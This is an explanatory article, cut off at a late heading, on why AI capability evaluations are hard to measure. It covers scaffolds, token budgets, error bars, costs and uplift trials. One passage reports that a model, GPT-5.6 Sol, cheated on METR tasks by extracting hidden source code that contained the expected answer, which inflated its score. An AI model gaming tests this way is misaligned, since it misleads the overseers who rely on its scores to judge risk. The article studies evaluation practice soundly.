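# Why the capabilities of advanced AI systems are hard to measure

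## What a capability score is and what depends on it

Capability evaluation is the testing of AI systems to find out what they can do. The systems are mostly large language models, which take in text and produce text, including computer code. Tests range from multiple-choice questions in biology to programming jobs that would take an engineer days. Developers test their own models before releasing them. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also test them, as do independent groups such as METR, a non-profit in Berkeley known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete. The field is quite new. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST put a draft guide for evaluators out for comment, and wrote in the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

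The vocabulary has not settled either. A capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions. A score is what it achieved on one particular test, and most of the trouble lies in getting from the score to the capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading. An evaluation, in the sense that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gave the word in 2025, is the whole process of measurement: the tasks, the test conditions, the grading and the reporting. (The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), uses the same word for the set of tasks alone. The Network joins nine countries and the European Union, so its usage may well spread.)

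### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the group's results and describes how it tests models. The test suite has over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can grade. METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and it uses the time they needed as the measure of difficulty. The headline result is a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which METR predicts that the system will succeed half the time. The range of difficulty matters because a benchmark can't distinguish between strong systems if they all fail or if they all solve nearly everything, which is known as saturation.

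Next METR connects the model to a scaffold. A language model by itself only returns text. The scaffold is software that repeatedly passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and prompts the model for the next step. A model with a scaffold is called an agent. METR tries out scaffolds on a small development set of tasks and fixes spurious failures. Getting the best performance out of a model in this way is called elicitation. METR then takes the final measurement on a separate, larger test set, because an evaluator who tuned the setup on the reported tasks would partly be measuring the tuning. The International Network lists failure to keep the two sets separate among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its rule of thumb is to reserve 20 to 30% of the tasks for the final result, which leaves only 10 to 15 tasks in a small benchmark of 50.

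METR launches six independent runs of every task in the test set, or about 1,000 runs in total. In each run, the agent works through many steps until it finishes or hits a limit on time or on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The runs could in theory be done in a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need fixing.

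A program grades the runs. (If no program can check an answer, evaluators often use a second language model as the grader, and the International Network advises them to compare a sample of its grades with human grades.) METR then checks whether the agent had enough tokens and whether it raised its score by cheating, either by exploiting a bug in the test or by breaking the rules of the task. Keyword searches and language models flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before the results go into the statistical analysis.

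The cheating check can affect a score more than everything before it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same simple scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating runs as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

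### The score belongs to a model, a scaffold and a budget

Even when nobody cheats, a capability score depends on more than the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case from that year. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. When Project Naptime put the same model into a new scaffold, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

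Changing the token limit has effects of a similar size. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI ran agents on its cybersecurity tasks with increasing token limits. One recent model's time horizon at 80% success rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to around four hours with 50 million. A low limit reduces performance most on the longest tasks. AISI's plausible explanation is that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human needs, so a fixed limit cuts off long tasks while short ones still get a full attempt. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

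*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that larger token budgets greatly improved performance in mathematics, cybersecurity and expert knowledge, and that newer models tend to reach higher performance at large budgets. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. The paper recommends that evaluators report performance as a curve over the budget. A score of 80% means that a particular model, in a particular scaffold and with a particular number of tokens, solved 80% of a particular set of tasks.

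### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A success is much stronger evidence about an AI system's capability than a failure. If an agent breaks into a test server without cheating, it can break into such a server, whatever later experiments show. This sets a lower bound on its capability, but does not establish how far the ability carries over to a real company's network, since real tasks do not come from a standardised set. A failure would set an upper bound only if the evaluator knew that no better prompt, scaffold, budget or further training would have turned it into a success, and evaluators hardly ever know that. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

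In AISI's 2026 tests, for example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model to be bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the exercise. McFadyen and colleagues note that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) went on to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, including Cooling Tower. The newer checkpoint may have been better, so its success doesn't prove that the first could have done it. Still, anyone who had treated the first failure as an upper limit on what the newer checkpoint could do would have been badly wrong.

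Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its best performance. For practical purposes, this is perhaps a little too strong. A score that stops rising as the evaluator raises the budget is some evidence of a limit, and AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" in this way. But this evidence applies only to the set-up tested, and McFadyen and colleagues point out that an apparent plateau may come from a timeout or a cap on the number of steps.

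### The margin of error

Chance adds a further gap, even with the model, scaffold and budget held fixed. Suppose that the tasks in a benchmark are independent draws from a large pool of similar tasks, and that the agent would solve a share *p* of the pool. Each task then yields a 1 with probability *p* and a 0 otherwise, and the variance of such a result is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* tasks divides the variance by *n*. The square root of that is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured success rate and the true one:

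SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The true *p* is unknown, so Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the measured rate instead. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate. If evaluators repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

If an agent solves 40 of 50 tasks, its success rate is 0.8, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 0.057. The margin is 1.96 times that, about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, halving it takes four times as many tasks, or 200. A margin of one point would take about 6,100. The margin is wider when comparing two agents. If a second agent solves 35 of the 50 tasks, the difference is ten points, with a margin of about 17 if the two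 results are treated as separate samples. Miller recommends comparing the agents task by task, which usually narrows the margin because agents tend to find the same tasks hard.

The margin of error depends heavily on the assumption that results are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent. Repeated runs of one task also can't be counted as separate tasks. In one of his examples, where the chances of success are spread evenly between zero and one, six runs per task shrink the margin by a third, and no number of runs would shrink it by more than about 42%, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

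Fifty tasks are also too few for the formula to be accurate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated benchmarks with known true rates and found that, at 100 tasks, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the standard Wilson interval, which for 40 out of 50 runs from about 67% to 89%, only slightly different from the simple formula's result. The simple formula breaks down at the extremes. If an agent fails every task, it gives a margin of zero, as if the agent were certain to keep failing. This matters in tests for dangerous abilities, where people would like to rely on a row of failures.

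Whichever interval one uses, it applies only to the set-up the evaluator tried. Its upper end limits what that set-up would score on similar tasks, but the model could score higher in a better set-up.

### What rests on the scores

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published frameworks that tie their decisions to their models' capabilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the common pattern. A developer names in advance abilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as giving people with basic technical training significant help in making and using biological weapons. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer (or a law) requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Before releasing a model, the developer assesses whether it has reached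 the threshold.

Governments act on the same information. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company previewed the models' capabilities to the US government before the June launch and, at the government's request, limited the initial release to a small group of trusted partners. Outside evaluators also rely on scores. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Its own time horizon measurement could not support that conclusion, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR cautioned against treating the exercise as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the right to review the text.

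Forecasts of AI progress also depend on capability scores. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, called METR's series the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable systems. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are too contrived to support this, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems can manage only much shorter tasks in messy real work. METR partly agrees, because its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. In November 2026 it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. One required models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

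To argue that a model is safe to release without extra safeguards, a developer has to establish an upper bound on its capabilities, showing that the model *cannot* do the dangerous thing, or at least that nobody with access could get it to. The Frontier Model Forum's standard methods are to show that the new model scores below one already judged safe, that it lacks a skill experts consider a bottleneck, or that it gives novices no useful help in a simulated attack. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this can work against human misuse, as long as the evaluators are better at elicitation than the attackers. They are more worried about a system that acts on its own and may use abilities that no evaluator found.

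Tests are worst at setting upper bounds on capability, and stronger models make the problem worse. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of METR's hardest tasks, ran from 5 to 66 hours. AISI had the same difficulty with Mythos Preview, which succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), states in its full title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

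Four obstacles account for most of the difficulty. The first is cost, because long runs with large budgets use up money and staff time. The second is sparsity, the shortage of hard tasks and of repeated runs on them. The third is uncertainty, which includes both the statistical margin of error and errors that extra runs would not remove. The fourth is emergence, which means that groups of agents can do things that tests of individual agents do not predict. None of the tasks in METR's original study involved interaction with another agent.

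## What evaluations cost

An evaluator pays for some things once and for others every time. The one-off costs are building the tasks and paying skilled people to attempt them, so that there is a human baseline to compare the agent with. After that, every run uses tokens, which the model's provider charges for, and many runs tie up computing hardware as well. Then somebody, or some program, has to grade the result. For one agent, the recurring part of the bill is

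cost = tasks × runs per task × (model usage + hardware + grading)

and it goes up again with every further model and scaffold.

*PaperBench* (2025) is a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, adds up the cost of running it. An agent built on OpenAI's o1 model uses about $400 of tokens per paper and occupies a graphics processor for 12 hours, which costs $18 at the article's rate of $1.50 an hour. Grading with another OpenAI model, o3-mini, costs about $66 per paper. The total is $484 per paper and $9,680 for all 20, which the article gives as about $9,500. Running this one agent eight times on each paper would cost more than $75,000.

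Both models are old (o1 came out in 2024), so these figures are a better guide to how the costs combine than to what the test would cost today. The proportions also vary a lot between benchmarks. Hardware makes up less than 4% of the PaperBench bill but about half of the MLE-bench bill. In MLE-bench, agents enter 75 machine learning competitions and have a graphics processor for 24 hours in each. One pass with o1-preview, another 2024 model, costs roughly $5,500, including $2,700 for 1,800 processor hours.

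More recent experiments need much more hardware. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes 153 runs by 18 frontier models on a contest to train a small language model faster. Each run used eight of Nvidia's H200 processors for up to eight days, so a full-length run takes 1,536 processor hours. Even at $2.50 an hour, the Hugging Face article's rate for the older H100, that costs about $3,800, not including the agent's tokens.

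### Experts and graders

Human baselines get more expensive as tasks get longer, because people have to do the tasks. In 2026, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity estimated what it would take to add 50 tasks to METR's suite that each take a skilled person 32 hours. With two people per task, this would require 3,200 hours of specialist work (50 × 32 × 2), which the researcher priced at more than a million dollars. Two years earlier, many academics had been shocked that GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, cost around a hundred thousand dollars.

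A million dollars for 3,200 hours implies a little over $300 an hour. That rate is easier to dispute than the number of hours, but even at $150 an hour, which METR paid software developers in an earlier trial, the baselines would cost $480,000. The design uses two people per task, which is about the fewest that can show whether one of them was unusually slow. These figures also exclude the cost of writing and testing the tasks and of attempts that had to be discarded.

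Agents also cost more to run on longer tasks. AISI found that token use is proportional to human working time, even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. AISI takes this as a sign that each task requires some minimum number of tokens, so the pattern would persist with more efficient agents. Moving from one-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks would then multiply the expert hours by 32 and the token bill by a similar factor.

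Grading is cheap when a program can check the answer. Otherwise, evaluators have to choose between paying people, which is expensive, and using language models, which may make mistakes. PaperBench uses a language model to check each submission against a long list of requirements, and according to the paper, this costs far less than hiring an expert. A simpler version of the benchmark that grades only the code reduces the grading cost to about $10 per paper. Using o1 as the grader would have cost about $830 per paper, twice the cost of running the agent.

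Automated graders can fail on exactly the models one wants to test. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, describes such a case in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its benchmark has AI agents do commissioned work such as floor plans and 3D models, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it until it agreed with the humans about four earlier agents, whose combined acceptance rate was 3.3%. The automated judge "badly overshot" on two newer models, so the Center kept paying human judges.

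When humans grade an evaluation, they have to start again with every new system. The second round of First Proof, a project that gives AI systems unpublished research problems in mathematics, had ten problems. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions from four systems, with two or three referees per submission, for a total of between 78 and 117 reviews.

The benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids paying for either baselines or graders. It has 68 conjectures, most of them from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and all of them were unsolved in August 2026, so there is no human solution time to measure. The agent has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and software checks the result. But much of the cost has moved into model usage, since writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. *Announcing FrontierMath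 Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, mentions a geometry result by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of what agent evaluations cost. The Princeton-based project ran agents using nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per run.

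Evaluation costs vary widely around the average. One evaluation on ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, cost $13 on average, while one on Online Mind2Web, which has 300 web navigation tasks, cost over $450. Much of the variation comes from token prices. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, while Google charged $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Kapoor and colleagues never ran Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000, half as much as all the other evaluations combined.

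Costs also vary widely within a single benchmark, such as GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web searches and reasoning. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the median evaluation on GAIA cost $140 and the most expensive cost $2,829, or about $17 per question. According to the Hugging Face article, the most expensive evaluation was of an agent built on OpenAI's o3, which answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, while another agent answered 57.6% correctly for $1,686.

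These figures use September 2025 prices and models that newer ones have long since overtaken, so they are a poor basis for budgeting a 2026 evaluation. Prices can also change when the model doesn't, and by then o3 had already become 80% cheaper since its release. The figures may well be too high for the same models today. But the newest models get more out of long runs, and a test that allows such runs can cost far more per task than anything in the leaderboard's tables.

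| Evaluation | What the price covers | Cost | Models behind the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | One agent, 75 competitions | about $5,500 | o1-preview (2024) |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 papers, with grading | about $9,500 | o1 and o3-mini (2024–25) |
| GAIA | One agent, 165 questions | $140 median, $2,829 maximum | 2025 models |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models, nine benchmarks | about $40,000 | 2025 models, September 2025 prices |
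| FrontierMath Erdős | One agent, 68 problems | about $20,000 | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |

The $40,000 doesn't include staff time, which was substantial. Before Kapoor and colleagues built their own software, setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week. Running its tasks one after another could take several more weeks, but they cut that to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. They also spent about $1,000 on customer service tests before discovering that the official scaffold contained examples from the test set, which made the results worthless. Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month, so larger evaluations of its models needed the company's special permission.

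Most of the money paid for only one run per task. The first practical difficulty Kapoor and colleagues list is that some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, so they couldn't afford the repeated trials needed for confidence intervals. The Hugging Face article estimates that eight runs per task would bring the total to roughly $320,000.

Running each task eight times instead of once costs eight times as much, and it is a rather poor way to make the average score more precise. In Miller's example, it narrows the margin of error by about 35%, hardly more than six runs do. Spending the same usage budget on single runs of eight times as many tasks would narrow it by about 65%, but someone has to build the extra tasks, and for long tasks that can cost more than the runs.

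Repeated runs are more useful to anyone who needs to know whether an agent is reliable. On τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, one agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs of a task. If every task had been equally hard, the agent would have passed all eight runs on less than 2% of tasks (0.6⁸). So it must have been able to do some tasks nearly every time and succeeded at others mostly by luck, and one run per task would not have been enough to tell them apart. By April 2026, the leaderboard had stopped adding new models so that its staff could work on reliability.

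### Running fewer tasks

Leaving out most of the questions makes ordinary question sets much cheaper to run. HELM, a collection of 42 tests that Stanford researchers published in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that Perlitz and colleagues later cut the computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking. Their procedure tests every model briefly, then tests only the top candidates thoroughly.

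Such large cuts are possible because these question sets are far bigger than a ranking requires. MMLU, a well-known collection of exam questions, has about 14,000, so the margin of error for a model that gets half of them right is less than one percentage point. With 100 questions picked at random, it would be about ten points, which is too wide to be of much use. But a model's answers to some questions predict its answers to many others. By choosing 100 questions with this in mind, tinyBenchmarks estimated the full score to within about 2%.

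Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten. They usually consist of dozens or hundreds of tasks, and with 50 tasks the margin of error is about 14 points even with all of them included. The tasks also overlap less. Ndzomga calculated the correlation between agents' results on different tasks in eight benchmarks, and the benchmark averages ranged from 0.03 to 0.30, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Noise must account for part of why these correlations are so low, since most of the data come from single runs. New agents also come with new scaffolds, so a selection of tasks that represented last year's agents well may not represent this year's.

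Ndzomga's solution is to keep only the tasks of medium difficulty. The evaluator first runs a few agents on the full benchmark and records what share of them solves each task. New agents then attempt only the tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70%. The evaluator periodically reruns the full benchmark to check that the short version still ranks agents in the same order.

This works because a task helps to rank two agents only when one solves it and the other fails. If the agents are picked at random and the task has a pass rate of *p*, the probability of this is about 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50% at a pass rate of 50%, 42% at 30% or 70%, 18% at 10%, and 2% at 1%. Ndzomga gets the same result from item response theory, the statistical theory behind school exams, in which the information a task carries about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). He chose the exact limits of 30% and 70%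 for practical reasons, to remove about half of the tasks, and the theory would also have allowed a band from 15% to 85%.

The filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, which makes an evaluation 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper (the Hugging Face article says 2 to 3.5). Evaluating one agent costs a median of roughly $800, and the filter saves about $450 of that. On Terminal-Bench, the short and full versions ranked the agents almost identically, even though 51 of the 101 agents had arrived after the launch, often with new types of scaffold. Across the benchmarks, the rank correlation averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. Random selections of the same size sometimes did as well, but the worst had a correlation of only 0.54.

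The selected tasks predicted agents' full scores much less well than their rankings. When Ndzomga tested agents with a scaffold that had played no part in the selection, even the best method on each benchmark explained only about 65% of the variation in full scores between agents, compared with 90% in the easiest test. He argues that this matters less than it seems, because unrepresentative tasks and faulty grading already distort the full scores, and they distort rankings less.

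That argument is fair for leaderboards but weaker for decisions about dangerous capabilities. A capability threshold is an absolute level, and Ndzomga himself says the method is unsuitable for claims about absolute capability. A ranking could show that a new model is weaker than one already judged safe, but developers can't make that argument about their strongest model. The filter also discards the tasks that nearly every previous agent failed. These tasks are useless for ranking those agents, but an evaluator would most want to run them if a new model might be able to do something no earlier model could.

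Keeping only tasks of middling difficulty has practical limits too. Only four of the 65 tasks in SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, were in the middle band, so there was almost nothing to keep. Ndzomga needed full results from five to ten agents before the selection became reliable, and from closer to fifteen before it was stable. A sudden jump in capability can also make the middling tasks easy, and the evaluator then has to pay to run the full benchmark again.

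Nobody seems to have found a general way to shorten benchmarks in which the agent trains a model. The agent has to wait for the training to finish, and a shorter time limit would change what the benchmark measures.

### The score as a curve over spending

A larger budget can raise the score itself as well as make the measurement more accurate. AISI found that raising the token limit from one million to ten million increased performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, and that raising it to five million increased performance on difficult academic questions by about 22%. On Terminal-Bench, agents were still improving at ten times the budget that public evaluations usually report. In AISI's tests of cyber abilities, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only at the larger budgets.

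AISI got the clearest curve from two simulated cyberattacks, one of them a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The agents' progress rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An agent that completed ten steps with 10 million tokens and gained the full 59% would complete about 16 steps with 100 million tokens and, if the line continued, about 22 with a billion.

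This kind of curve has no natural stopping point for an evaluator, because the next six steps always cost ten times as much as the last six. But these sums are not large for a serious attacker. At the price of Opus 4.1, 100 million input tokens would cost $1,500 before any discounts. An evaluator paying for several runs of several models on dozens of tasks may find this too much for each attempt, but a criminal group with one target might not. It would therefore make sense to base the budget on what the attackers of concern could spend, rather than on how much grant money is left, as probably happens too often.

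The Holistic Agent Leaderboard found that raising a model's reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This seems to contradict AISI, but the two experiments varied different things. The leaderboard varied the reasoning setting, which for Anthropic's models went up to only 4,096 tokens, while AISI varied the budget for the whole attempt, which ran to millions of tokens. The leaderboard's models were also older, and most of its comparisons rested on single runs. It does show that expensive agents are often a waste of money. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

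Epoch AI's results on FrontierMath Erdős illustrate how much can depend on the budget. Five models each had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, giving it an official score of 3%. Its full run cost about $20,000. The other four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

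Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, raising the budgets and changing parts of the set-up. This brought the total to five problems. The table shows what Epoch paid for each successful attempt.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

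The three additional solutions each cost more than $300, so the limit in the official test would have stopped all three successful attempts. No single solution was particularly expensive, but failed attempts, including 172 at problems that Astra never solved, brought the total to over $220,000. Including failed attempts, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each. Epoch stresses that the five solutions are not a benchmark score, because it did not give every problem the same number of attempts or use the same set-up throughout.

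Even $220,000 was far from enough to solve all the problems that could be solved. According to the benchmark's own page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. These don't belong on the same curve, since a different system may have produced them at a cost that no one outside the company knows. Still, Astra's 3% in September did not mean that nearly all such problems were out of reach for AI. Adamczewski and Bloom designed the benchmark partly because companies announce their successes without saying how many attempts they made or what these cost. A fixed budget makes the models comparable but doesn't measure what they could do with more money.

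If an evaluation's budget is set in dollars, a price cut could raise a model's score without any change to the model. Epoch AI measures spending at each provider's standard prices, so if a provider made a model 80% cheaper, as OpenAI did with o3, the same $300 would buy five times as many tokens. A dollar budget is reasonable if the question is what somebody could do with $300. A token limit would be better for tracking the abilities of the models themselves, although tokens aren't quite comparable between models either.

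### Trials with people

Some questions about AI can't be answered by running an agent on its own. To test whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, researchers can run an uplift study, in which they give beginners laboratory work, let a random half use the model, and compare how far each group gets. These studies cost money, but the bigger problem is that they take months, and adding computers doesn't make the participants work faster.

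The best-known example in biology is a randomised trial with 153 novices, which ran in mid-2025. The results came out in February 2026, the same month as Claude Opus 4.6, and by then the models tested were from well before the current generation. If an old model helped substantially, that would still suggest that a stronger successor helps too. Developers would want to rely on a finding of no help, but such a finding can't be assumed to hold for newer models.

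In February 2026, METR reported that its second trial of how much AI speeds up software developers was probably missing data on the most active AI users. METR believed this was mainly because developers had come to expect more from AI, which presumably made them less willing to do work in which they might have to go without it. Pay had also dropped from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50 in the second, which METR thought had probably contributed. In any case, METR expects the problem to grow as AI improves.

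On 30 November 2026, METR published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot of another design. METR randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. All of them had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to make a script for training a language model run faster. Nobody has to work without AI in this design, and participants can't pick tasks that suit the model they have, but it measures only how much better one model is than another on one task. It is quicker than a trial lasting months, but Fable 5 already had a successor when METR published the pilot. Epoch had tested Fable 5.1 in September.

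A forum post, *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes a cheaper method, in which engineers do 50 tasks with the latest AI, at about an hour per task, and evaluators compare the results with estimates of how long the tasks would take without AI. It estimates that this would cost around $10,000 for every new model, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as cybersecurity. The method saves money by replacing the group without AI with an estimate, so the result can only be as good as the estimate. Amy Deng of METR tried another approach. She examined 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to see whether they could be used to set an upper limit on the productivity gains. This needs no new experiment, but the transcripts only cover what the staff chose to use the agent for.

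### Who can afford to check

For a company that spends $50 million to $100 million training a model, an evaluation like the Holistic Agent Leaderboard with eight runs per task would add less than 1% to the cost. But *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* notes that for a university group, one expensive GAIA evaluation can exceed a graduate student's annual travel budget. Comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each, about what a publishable study would need, costs more than $150,000. The article concludes that universities, government institutes and journalists are now often limited by money rather than technical ability, and that evaluation is becoming concentrated in the companies that build the models.

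This is perhaps truer of expensive benchmarks than of evaluation as a whole. AISI can pay for runs of 100 million tokens, and Epoch spent over $220,000 on a single benchmark. Outsiders without such budgets often depend on developers for help. Kapoor and colleagues had grants from several foundations and also received free credits from OpenAI to test its models. There is no sign that the credits affected their results, but a company that decides who gets free credits has some influence over which tests are run.

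The Hugging Face article proposes that groups share their results so that they don't pay for the same runs again. A developer, an academic group and an auditor may each test the same model on the same benchmark, then publish only a single percentage that is of no use to the others. If they shared the full record of every run in a common format, the next group could spend its money on new evaluations. The EvalEval Coalition, which works on evaluation methods, has built such a format, called Every Eval Ever. According to the article, using each expensive result just twice would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks combined. That looks too optimistic, because using every result twice would at most halve the bill, and Ndzomga's filter alone saves about as much on most of the agent benchmarks he tested.

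A better reason to share results and records is that other researchers can use them. Ndzomga could develop his filter only because two leaderboards had published their results task by task. Kapoor and colleagues found the leaked examples in the customer service test by having a language model search the records of the runs. Anyone with access to those records could have done the same without paying for the runs again. Reading the records is often affordable even for outside groups that can't pay to test a frontier model.

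But records from old models don't show what a new model can do, and decisions are usually about the new one. Somebody has to pay for its first runs. If only the developer can afford to, outsiders are checking results from runs for which the developer chose the tasks, scaffold and budget. Publishing everything can also spoil the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents came across the correct answer online, in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face or in a research paper. An evaluator who releases complete solutions to a set of 32-hour tasks may soon need another 3,200 hours of expert time to replace them.

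## Too few hard tasks

Long tasks are expensive to build and time, so benchmarks tend to have few of them, and the strongest models soon solve most of those. METR's time horizon is the best-documented example because METR publishes the results of individual runs along with its estimates. Anyone can therefore check how much an estimate depends on a handful of the longest tasks.

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 to track AI progress over several years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why benchmarks couldn't do this. Once AI systems master one benchmark, somebody writes a harder one, and scores on the two aren't comparable. No benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, which barely managed a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote complex programs. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and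 rated each task by how long it takes a skilled person. The easiest set has 66 small steps of software work that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. The largest, HCAST, has longer jobs in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The third, RE-Bench, has research engineering problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. By this measure, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

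### The curve behind the number

METR doesn't get a model's horizon by looking for tasks of exactly the right length. It fits a curve to the results on all the tasks:

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, *p* is the model's probability of success, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. Because the logarithms are to base 2, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), by exp(−β). A task four times as long as the horizon is two doublings beyond it, so its odds of success are exp(−2β).

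Two published figures determine the curve for Claude Opus 4.5. On its original suite of 170 tasks, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 289 minutes, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so β × log₂(289/27) must equal ln 4, or 1.386. The two horizons are 3.42 doublings apart, so β is about 0.41, which means the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task length doubles.

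That gentle slope implies a success rate of about 71% on one-hour tasks, 43% on eight-hour tasks and 33% on 16-hour tasks. The Decoder interprets the gap between the two horizons as a sign that the model did unusually well on long tasks, since its 80% horizon was no better than that of older models.

### What a solved task adds

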